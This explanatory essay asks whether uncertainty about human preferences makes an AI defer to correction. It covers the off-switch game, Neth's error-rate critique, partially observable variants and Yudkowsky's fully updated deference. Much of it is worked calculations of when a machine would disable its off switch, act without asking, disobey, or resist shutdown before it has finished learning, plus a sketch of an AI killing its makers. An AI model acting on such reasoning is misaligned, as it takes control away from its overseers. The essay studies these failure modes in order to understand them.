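# Does uncertainty about human preferences keep an AI system from over-optimising long-term goals?

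## What does it mean for a machine to be uncertain about preferences that have no time limit?

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine works out what people want from evidence, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who proposes machines that pursue human preferences but start out not knowing what those preferences are. Russell hopes such a machine will ask people what they want, listen to them and let them stop it. Critics doubt that it will keep doing so once it becomes very capable. They are most doubtful when the preferences concern the far future, because a small mistake about what people want could do great harm if a machine acted on it for centuries with vast resources. The debate uses terms from decision theory.

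### Utility, probability and evidence

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses two bets to show why such a function is needed. Bet A pays $10,000,000 for certain. Bet B has a 1 per cent chance of paying $1,000,000,100, so it is worth $10,000,001 on average, a dollar more than A. Russell expects most readers to take A anyway. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli explained choices like this by supposing that people value money by its usefulness to them, or utility, and that each further dollar adds less utility. When Russell asked graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would make them give up a sure ten million, they answered around 50 per cent.

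The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. People can maximise expected utility without calculating anything, as when a cyclist without brakes steers into one wall at ten miles per hour to avoid hitting another at twenty.

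Decision theorists have mostly modelled uncertainty about the world while treating values as fixed. London and Mohseni (2025) point out this gap in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* and extend one standard framework to agents who are still refining their values. Value learning likewise treats the utility function as uncertain. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent be given a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed.

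For example, a robot might look after a garden without knowing whether the owner likes it tidy or wild. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing evidence, is 0.6 for tidy and 0.4 for wild. Mowing the long grass has a utility of 10 if the owner likes a tidy garden and −20 if the owner likes a wild one, because a lost meadow takes years to grow back. Leaving the grass alone has a utility of 0. The expected utility of mowing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot leaves the grass alone.

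Then the owner stops to pull weeds out of the path. The robot's model of people gives this a probability of 0.8 if the owner likes tidiness and 0.3 if not. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability, giving 0.48 and 0.12, then rescales these to add up to 1. The posterior, or probability after the evidence, is 0.8 for tidy and 0.2 for wild. Mowing now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the robot mows, with a one-in-five chance of destroying something the owner loves. Its decision also depends on the model's figures of 0.8 and 0.3 for how likely each type of owner is to pull weeds, which somebody had to supply.

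### Russell's three principles

On page 173 of the book, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He addresses these principles to researchers and does not mean them as laws for a machine to obey.

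Because the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it gives no weight to its own survival, except where its survival is useful to people or they would mind losing it. This design departs from what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down an objective and the machine optimises it, regardless of what they forgot to include. Most of the safety is supposed to come from the machine's uncertainty about what people prefer. If a crowd shouts at it to stop, an uncertain machine can treat the shouting as evidence about those preferences, whereas a machine that is sure of its goal has no reason to listen, because it already has the best plan for that goal.

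Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses "behaviour" to include inaction, commands, permissions, artefacts and social structures as well as ordinary choices. People constantly infer purposes from behaviour. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell gives the example of a man who presses buttons on a cash machine and takes the money. Onlookers think he is getting cash. When he steps back and does it again, they wonder whether he is trying to beat the withdrawal limit. Then they notice a camera and realise that he is acting in a film. Russell thinks machines could build a general prior about people in a similar way, from books and other sources, and refine it for each individual they meet.

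The formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The human and the machine share one utility function, but only the human knows it. The machine starts with a prior over that function and updates it as both act, so the human can teach as well as demonstrate.

Russell defines preferences broadly, writing that they "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". He imagines someone watching two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail to amount to living it. That person could then say which life is better or call them equal. The 2022 essay has a more technical phrase for the same thing, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

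The remark about the future is about how far ahead people's preferences reach. Someone may care whether a forest is still standing in five hundred years, and a machine that serves this person takes that preference into account. This does not mean that the year 2500 counts as much as next year, or that outcomes can keep improving without limit.

A machine that learned all this would be doing ambitious value learning, which Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, for the machine to maximise. Narrow value learning aims only at the preferences that bear on a particular task. Shah studies the ambitious kind under the assumption of unlimited data and computing power, and acknowledges that this hides some problems. A real machine might start acting on its estimate of the utility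 function before the estimate had settled, or rely on it in circumstances where it no longer holds.

### Time, resources and the utility scale

The horizon of a system is how far into the future outcomes count in its choices. Discounting makes later outcomes count for less, by what Russell calls a sort of mental interest rate. In the usual formula the utility of a sequence of events is a sum of rewards,

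U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and steps of a year, a reward fourteen years away counts for about half as much as the same reward today, and one a century away for about 0.6 per cent. Russell notes that the sum rests on an assumption, stationarity, which rational agents need not satisfy: if two futures begin with the same event, a preference between them must stay the same once that event has happened.

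Discounting can give an endless future a finite value. In the 2022 essay, Russell uses it to estimate what advanced AI might be worth. Raising everyone to a respectable standard of living in a developed country would lift world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra income is worth $13.5 quadrillion today, even though it never stops. That total depends on the yearly gain staying level. If the gain grew by more than 5 per cent a year, the total would be infinite.

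An objective is unbounded when its attainable value has no upper limit as resources or time grow. The standard example is a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) retells it, a superintelligent robot with the goal of making paper clips eventually turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. Its goal has no deadline, no budget and no number of clips that would be enough. An objective can have one of these limits and lack another, but they are easy to confuse in this example because the robot's goal lacks all three.

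Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to show that a goal can have a place, a deadline and a maximum utility, yet put no limit on the resources used to pursue it. A broomstick must fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then and 0 otherwise. The workshop still floods, because the broomstick maximises expected utility and can never be perfectly certain that the cauldron is full. Its cameras may be faulty, or its memory corrupt. One more bucket always raises the probability by some tiny amount, and the utility function includes no penalty for adding it.

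Arbital's suggested repair changes the decision rule. A broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 can carry out such a plan and stop. (Flooding the workshop would also pass that test, so the repair is only partial.)

A utility scale can lack an upper limit even when the goal has a deadline. A system told to make as much money as possible by Friday has a short horizon but no maximum score. Diminishing returns, as Bernoulli described them, do not necessarily create a maximum. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, without end. Human preferences, as Russell describes them, have no time limit. Whether they have a maximum utility depends on people, and how many resources a machine would use to satisfy them depends partly on its decision rule.

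### How a proxy parts from its target

A proxy is the estimated objective that a system optimises in place of the true one. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy so far that the true objective falls while the proxy rises.

Social media feeds are a simple case, which Russell uses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The software that chooses what users see typically maximises clicks, or something close to them, as a stand-in for showing people things they value. For a while the two coincide, because a feed that matches someone's interests earns more clicks. But the software can also earn more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable, since it is then easier to choose things they will click on. Russell says this may be contributing to polarisation in many countries, and that level of caution is about right. The example is useful whatever the size of the effect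 on politics, because the mechanism is clear.

As an invented example, let x be how strongly the software optimises for clicks, and suppose the number of clicks equals x while the real benefit to users equals x − x²/10. Both rise until x = 5. Beyond that, the benefit falls while clicks keep rising at the same rate, so the click count alone doesn't show that the benefit has peaked. Beyond x = 10, users would be better off with no feed.

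Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why hard optimisation tends to go wrong in this way. An early proposal by Bill Hibbard was to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a more powerful system produce as many of them as possible. Nearly every smiling, human-shaped thing in past experience has been a person about two metres tall whose life matters. But the way to get the most smiling things is to make tiny, cheap animatronic dolls. The objective doesn't include size or moral worth, so the optimiser sacrifices both for a higher count. Soares quotes Russell's more general point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

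Patching the goal helps less than one might expect, because the system is still maximising the count. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them, and if the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

None of this requires the machine to be certain of its goal. The garden robot's weighted average of tidy and wild is also a proxy, and it could be a bad one. Russell grants that if no evidence could ever resolve the uncertainty, the machine can average over the possible objectives, which leaves an ordinary decision problem with one definite objective. He adds that this averaging is invalid while the machine can still get more evidence about what people want. Much of the disagreement between Russell and his critics is about how widely that qualification applies.

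### Accepting correction and holding back

An uncertain machine raises two separate questions. The first is whether it lets people change its course or switch it off. The second is whether, when no one corrects it, it still avoids extremes that are best according to its estimate of human preferences but not according to the true preferences.

In the correction question, deference means that the machine lets a human approve, change or stop an action it could have taken alone. "Corrigible" is a stronger term, describing a system willing to let its operators correct, change or shut it down even if its goals are wrong. Holding back has no settled name, which may be one reason people overlook it. Russell lists deference and holding back as separate results. The first is that a robot unsure of human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off. The second is that it will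 generally be "minimally invasive", avoiding changes to features of the world whose value it does not know. These results come from different papers, and proving one does not prove the other.

The social media feed accepts correction, but only in the weak sense that it has no means of resisting it. Its owners can rewrite its objective or unplug it whenever they like. Until they do, it maximises clicks without restraint. An off switch limits the harm only if somebody notices it, wants it to end and acts in time. Companies may leave a harmful recommender running because it makes them money, as the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview notes.

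Rohin Shah describes the opposite case in his newsletter on Russell's book, where he comments on the off-switch game, a one-round model in which a machine can act, shut itself down or wait for a human's decision. If the game continued, he suggests, a machine fairly confident that doing nothing is harmless might disable its off switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it understood why the human had wanted to shut it down. The machine would have refused correction without doing any damage. Shah finds this less than great but "hardly a catastrophic outcome", and expects really bad results only if the machine becomes confident in the wrong objective. People watching the machine might be more worried, since they couldn't tell whether it had disabled its switch in order to wait or to act.

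## Why would uncertainty make a machine defer, and what does the proof require?

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that this reason can disappear when a machine pursues a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The proof takes a few lines, and hardly anyone disputes its algebra, but people have since argued about its premises.

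### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can carry out an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0, so U is positive if the action is better for the human than switching off and negative if it is worse.

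| Robot's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the payoff in the table, because the robot's objective is the human's utility. Let Δ be the robot's incentive to wait, meaning the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

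Δ = E[waiting] − max(E[U], 0)

Now suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Compared with acting at once, waiting then spares her the harm of a bad action. Compared with switching off, it keeps the benefit of a good one. The robot's incentive is the smaller of these gains:

Δ = min{ P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }

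Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the best alternative. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are positive and waiting is strictly best. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan does better, on average, by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to an older one about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse on average by looking at free evidence before choosing. The human's decision is such evidence because it reveals whether U is positive, so the robot has a reason to keep a switch that a rational person controls. It has no such reason to keep a switch that only a random event such as lightning can trigger, because a random shutdown reveals nothing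 about U. Waiting to see whether lightning strikes yields only a fraction of E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0.

### Rob, Alice and the hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with a personal assistant, Rob, that has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. Neth (2025) works through the same example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* before criticising the theorem.

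Booking outright is worth 10, the middle of the range. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. If she says no, nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking outright, which matches the formula because asking removes a 40 per cent chance of a harm that averages 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

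Neth then makes Rob more confident by moving the range to −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain from asking has dropped from 8 to 0.5, because greater confidence shrinks both the chance of harm and its average size. For any range 100 wide with its lowest value at −L, where L is at most 50, the gain is L²/200, so cutting the worst case to a quarter of its size cuts the gain to a sixteenth.

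A robot that is certain the hotel is right gains nothing by asking a rational Alice, and expects to lose by asking an Alice who might wrongly say no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that, for a robot with no uncertainty, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

### What mistaken refusals do

Their example of a human who is far from rational is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child can't judge whether something has gone wrong.

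For less extreme cases they assume that the human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β at 10, she allows an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 40 about 98 per cent of the time, so she mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

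Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. The other term is what it gains because her interventions follow her interests. The incentive to defer rises with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of her judgement, and it can be negative if the robot is confident and she is erratic.

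Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the particular error curve. Their analysis implies that asking beats acting, for any belief and any pattern of human error, when

P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average benefit

The left-hand side is the harm she prevents, and the right-hand side is the benefit she blocks by mistake. Her mistaken approvals shrink the left-hand side, but they cannot make asking worse than acting, because a robot that doesn't ask goes ahead in those cases too. A robot that favours its own plan stops asking because she would sometimes wrongly say no.

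Neth shows how few of those it takes. Suppose Alice's yes and no get swapped with probability e. For the confident Rob, whose range is −10 to 90, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

This falls below 40, the value of booking outright, once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Repeating the calculation for other ranges shows how much the answer depends on Rob's confidence. The last row of the table extends the example.

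| Alice's possible utility | Book outright | Ask, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Errors at these rates are easy to imagine, since Rob may mishear, and Alice may lie about what she wants, deceive herself, or answer strategically. Designers could build Rob to assume that people never mislead, but Neth points out that it would then do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

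Higher stakes don't by themselves make Rob more careful. Neth imagines Rob considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, a side effect Russell also discusses. If the possible benefits and harms are both a million times larger than in the hotel case, the threshold is still 1.2 per cent, because both sides of the comparison have grown by the same factor.

Neth credits a referee with the reply that a machine shouldn't always obey people if it knows they sometimes give the wrong answer. That is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right objective, and writing down the right prior over objectives is presumably about as hard. A badly chosen prior hardly matters when Alice is perfectly rational, since Rob will ask her anyway, but when she is fallible it can make Rob confident enough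 to ignore her. This is the most damaging point in the paper, because it requires only a small rate of human error and no unusual decision theory.

A machine can be too uncertain to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who sets a robot's level of uncertainty before selling it to an unknown customer. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that hardly knows what its owner wants also makes poor proposals.

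### When the machine learns from a person's choices

The original game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns its beliefs from data. The human first sends it a set of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers her utility function from these choices, then considers a new recipe, which it can adopt, reject in favour of the old one, or leave to her to decide on. She is boundedly rational, which here means that she may pick the worse of two options when their utilities are close.

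The main result depends on whether the human is rational and whether the robot is uncertain. With a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is always optimal if the robot is uncertain. With a boundedly rational human, a robot that has no uncertainty never defers, and whether an uncertain robot defers depends on the numbers, as it did for Rob. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a boundedly rational human.

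Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. Robots that tracked their margin of error deferred in some simulations, but a robot that reduced the same data to a single best estimate never did. Thirty noisy choices leave a lot of uncertainty, so this robot's certainty came from its method of calculation. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions, such as ordinary neural networks.

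Asking must also reduce the payoff only slightly. If every message reduces it, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected gain outweighs the reduction. The confident Rob won't ask if the reduction is more than 0.5, and interrupting a busy person could easily reduce the payoff by more than that. The paper advises people who value their power to supervise not to penalise the machine for asking.

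A person may also look irrational when she isn't. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who cannot rank two options because each is better in a different respect. If the system makes her choose anyway, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she has a single ranking will treat the reversal as an error, and so has less reason to defer to her. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices, asking people which of two answers they prefer without letting them say they can't compare the two.

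### Would the machine want to know?

Neth also questions whether machines will value the human's answer at all. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility, loses no utility by gathering evidence and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Some philosophers, notably Lara Buchak, defend decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Agents that follow such a rule sometimes refuse free evidence because it might mislead them. Suppose a robot can leave things alone and get 0, or gamble and get either 1 or −1. It expects the human to recommend the gamble one time in ten, and such a recommendation is right nine times in ten. Without a recommendation, the robot would not gamble. Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent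 might use the square of the probability. After a recommendation, the gamble is worth −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62, so the robot would take it. But when the robot is deciding whether to ask, asking offers a 1 per cent chance of −1, a 90 per cent chance of 0 and a 9 per cent chance of 1. The robot values this at −1 + 0.99² + 0.09², or about −0.01, which is worse than the 0 it gets by never asking. An expected-utility maximiser would value asking at 0.08 and ask.

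Here the robot that doesn't ask also leaves the world alone, so no one is harmed. But if the outcome of acting were certain and the outcome of leaving the world alone were uncertain, the same calculation would lead the robot to act without asking.

Similar problems arise for agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Designers could avoid both sets of problems by sticking to expected utility. Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that are too.

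The requirement that the machine be certain it will update correctly is harder to meet by design. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can at best approximate it. A capable machine would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. Neth argues that for any nonzero probability of such a failure, there is some situation in which refusing free evidence maximises expected utility.

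Even a machine that values learning what Alice wants may not value deferring to her. Alice's answer takes effect if Rob defers, but Rob can still book the hotel after hearing it if it only listens. When Alice's error rate is 2 per cent, the confident Rob expects 39.7 from deferring and 40 from listening. Listening is worth the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever Alice said. After a no, it would put the chance that she really dislikes the hotel at about 84 per cent and still book, because the possible benefit is so much larger than the possible harm.

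These arguments show that deference can fail, but give less evidence of how often it would. Neth accepts that Rob might defer most of the time, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading signals are widespread. Russell has described his goal as "provably beneficial" AI, but a proof that relies on strong assumptions may not apply to real machines, and the weaker assumptions that apply widely aren't enough to prove deference. This is a reason not to call deference guaranteed, but uncertainty could still make it more likely, which would be enough for some designers.

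### What the machine knows and the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell (2024), gave each player some private information. They kept the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared, so any failure to defer must come from the players having different information.

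In one of their games a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

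Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user must decide based only on her version number. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. Across the four cases, the pair gets an average of 1.

The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The user knows about this arrangement, so she can infer from a request that the code is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. The four cases now yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. In one case in four, it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped had she known the code was legacy.

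Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant where the version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best arrangement has the assistant run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

The natural remedy is to let the assistant say what it has seen. If it can pass on everything, it can always wait without any loss, and in the original file game the average payoff rises to 2. A limited channel can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the machine sees one of three situations, two of them rare and the third common, with larger payoffs attached to the rare ones. If it can send only one message, which tells the human nothing, it does best by always waiting. With two messages, it can use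 them to tell the rare situations apart, and act alone in the common one. Since the rare situations can be as rare as one likes, a single extra message can take the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring. With three messages it can always defer again. (With the payoffs as printed, another arrangement in which the machine always waits does equally well when there are two messages. Raising the machine's smallest gain in the common situation by half breaks the tie and preserves the result.)

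In all these games the machine avoids the off switch because doing so raises the human's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person cares about, in which case maximising it by avoiding shutdown is less reassuring. They leave open whether their examples resemble common situations, but the gap in knowledge is realistic enough, since a highly capable machine will often know things that its overseers don't. In the extreme case where the human knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't, one optimal arrangement is for the machine never to ask.

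### Obedience and value

Three of the four people who devised the off-switch game later argued, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), that a good machine should sometimes disobey. They modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence about her preferences, then either follows it or does something else that looks better for her. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot with a correct model of her can serve her better by sometimes disobeying.

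In the simulations, which gave the robot ten possible actions at each step, its obedience declined as it learned, until it followed the human's orders only when they were the best options available. The less rational she was, the more the robot could gain from disobedience in the long run, although it also took longer to learn from her. Deference that comes from uncertainty therefore tends to decline as the machine gathers evidence. It may end in full updating, when the machine expects no further evidence about her preferences to be worth gathering.

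Those gains depend on the robot having a good model of what the person cares about. Irrelevant extra features in the model made the simulated robot more obedient. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Evidence about the features the robot does track won't repair this misspecification.

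Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The robot can estimate the human's preferences from her orders alone, ignoring its prior. It then obeys her first order whenever some preferences its model allows would make that order the best one. The robot can also obey every order during a trial period, ten orders long in their simulations, and check how often its estimate from a first order would have led it to follow that order. Frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something, in which case it should keep obeying. They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience in the meantime. This advice is sensible, but a designer who follows it is adding deference directly because the robot's uncertainty doesn't produce enough.

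### One action and one judge

Even if all its premises hold, the theorem covers only one decision about one proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's response is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, get that information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition of the result, along with calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are informative enough.

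The theorem also takes the proposed action as given, though a real machine has to choose what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare several ways of choosing, including picking the option that improves most on the status quo and picking the one the human is most likely to approve, which they call "corporate". Under the corporate method, a rational human would still reject anything harmful, but a fallible one would face proposals that the machine had selected because she was likely to approve them.

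The proof's most important assumption is that the human knows what the action is worth to her. Alice can probably judge a hotel, but someone who cares whether a forest is still standing in five hundred years can't judge a plan for the world's forests in the same way, because she would need to foresee its effects over centuries. If she misses a flaw in the plan and approves it, the robot will carry it out, even though it deferred to her exactly as the theorem predicts.

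## Does the machine stop deferring once it has learned all it can?

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a real machine could keep control of its own switch while learning what people want by watching them, reading their writing or asking them questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a capable machine would prefer to do this. The machine has a reason to defer because people know more than it does about their own preferences, but it loses that reason once it has learned what they know. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

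### Learning first, then acting alone

Suppose a machine considers three hypotheses about what people want, A, B and C, and gives each a probability of one third. An outcome that is good under one hypothesis is worthless under the other two. The machine believes that people know which hypothesis is right and would pursue what they want fairly well if they were in control. The scores below are invented for illustration. A score of 100 is the best the machine could do if it knew the truth from the start.

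| The machine's option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Guess one hypothesis and act on it | 33 |
| Divide its resources equally among all three | 33 |
| Shut down and leave people in control | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which hypothesis is right, then act | 95 |

Shutting down scores much better than guessing because people, though less capable than the machine, would pursue the right goal. If the table listed only these two options, uncertainty would make the machine defer. But the machine can also learn first, which loses it 5 points for time and effort, and then pursue the right goal better than people could.

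The machine can even learn from an attempt to shut it down. Suppose it starts to pursue A and sees its programmers running for the switch. It concludes that A is wrong and that B and C are equally likely. A guess is now worth 50, still less than the 60 it expects from human control. But the machine already has this evidence, whether or not the programmers reach the switch, and it has only two hypotheses left to tell apart, so its best option is still to stay on and learn.

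Giving the machine more hypotheses makes little difference. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, a guess is worth only 0.1, so human control looks far better. But the machine can still learn quickly which hypothesis is right, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one in a thousand, and twenty are enough for one in a million.

Building a machine that believes human behaviour reveals nothing about which hypothesis is right would remove the learning option, but it would also remove the machine's reason to defer. The machine expects 60 from human control because it thinks people act differently depending on which hypothesis is true, which makes their behaviour evidence about the answer. Uncertainty that no observation could settle wouldn't keep the machine deferring either, since it can average over that uncertainty, as Russell grants.

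But the figure of 60 may be too low. People who shut a machine down would probably repair it and try again, so the alternative is human control followed by a better machine. If they had a 90 per cent chance of building a successor worth 100, and otherwise managed 60 by themselves, shutting down would be worth 96 and the machine should agree to it. This requires the machine to believe that its successor would learn what people want better than it would itself, and a machine that trusts its own way of learning has little reason to believe that.

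### Resisting before the learning is done

A machine that foresees this may have a reason to protect itself from the start. Suppose it expects a 20 per cent chance that people will shut it down before it has finished learning. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 95 = 88. Disabling the switch first is worth 95 minus any value lost by disabling it, so this is the better choice if the loss is below 7. The machine would have this incentive while it still gives A, B and C equal probability.

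Yudkowsky argues more generally that if people can predict that a machine will eventually want to run things without them, a machine that reasons at least as well can predict it too. It would then act on that prediction now, regardless of its current uncertainty.

The calculation, though, treats people's reasons for pressing the switch as unrelated to whether the machine should continue. Under the assumptions of the off-switch theorem, a person presses the switch only when shutdown is better for her, so a press would prove that the machine's estimate of 95 was wrong. The machine would resist only if it thought people might press the switch by mistake, perhaps because they can't tell how well it will serve them once it has learned. That would be a reasonable belief about people who can't see inside it.

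Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives more weight to the evidence a shutdown request would give the machine. An urgent request suggests that something may be badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine thinks its plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of being catastrophic. It expects people to make such a request 90 per cent of the time if the plan is catastrophic and 1 per cent if it isn't. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8 per cent. The machine should then stop if the catastrophe would be more than about eleven times as bad as the plan would otherwise be good. Before the request, the threshold was about a thousand times.

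Thorstad expects many machines to prefer shutdown once people have asked for it. Anyone who thinks the machines would carry on regardless has to assume that they badly misunderstand human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Thorstad adds that a machine could sometimes disobey without seriously harming people, just as a dog that doesn't always obey still won't eat its owner.

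This is a good reason for the machine to abandon its plan, but a weaker reason to shut down. It could drop the plan, stay on and find out what had frightened people. Shutting down is better only if the machine expects its judgement to still be worse than theirs after accounting for their alarm. A system that updates on all its evidence normally expects its updated judgement to be the best available. Yudkowsky considers it an open problem how to make a machine doubt even the conclusions it would reach after hearing every objection.

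### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, retold Yudkowsky's argument as a comic sketch. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) A machine plans to fill the universe with paper clips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers try to shut it down, telling it that if it goes ahead now it will never be sure about the colour, whereas people left in control would probably fill the universe with things in the colour they like. The machine asks them their favourite colour. They say red, so it kills them all and makes red paper clips.

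Alexander showed the piece to Russell and Yudkowsky and published their replies. Russell thought Alexander had misunderstood his proposal. The machine in the sketch is completely certain that people want paper clips, which Russell thought was possible only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A properly built machine would begin with a weak prior, which leaves many possibilities open, and converge gradually. Meanwhile, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

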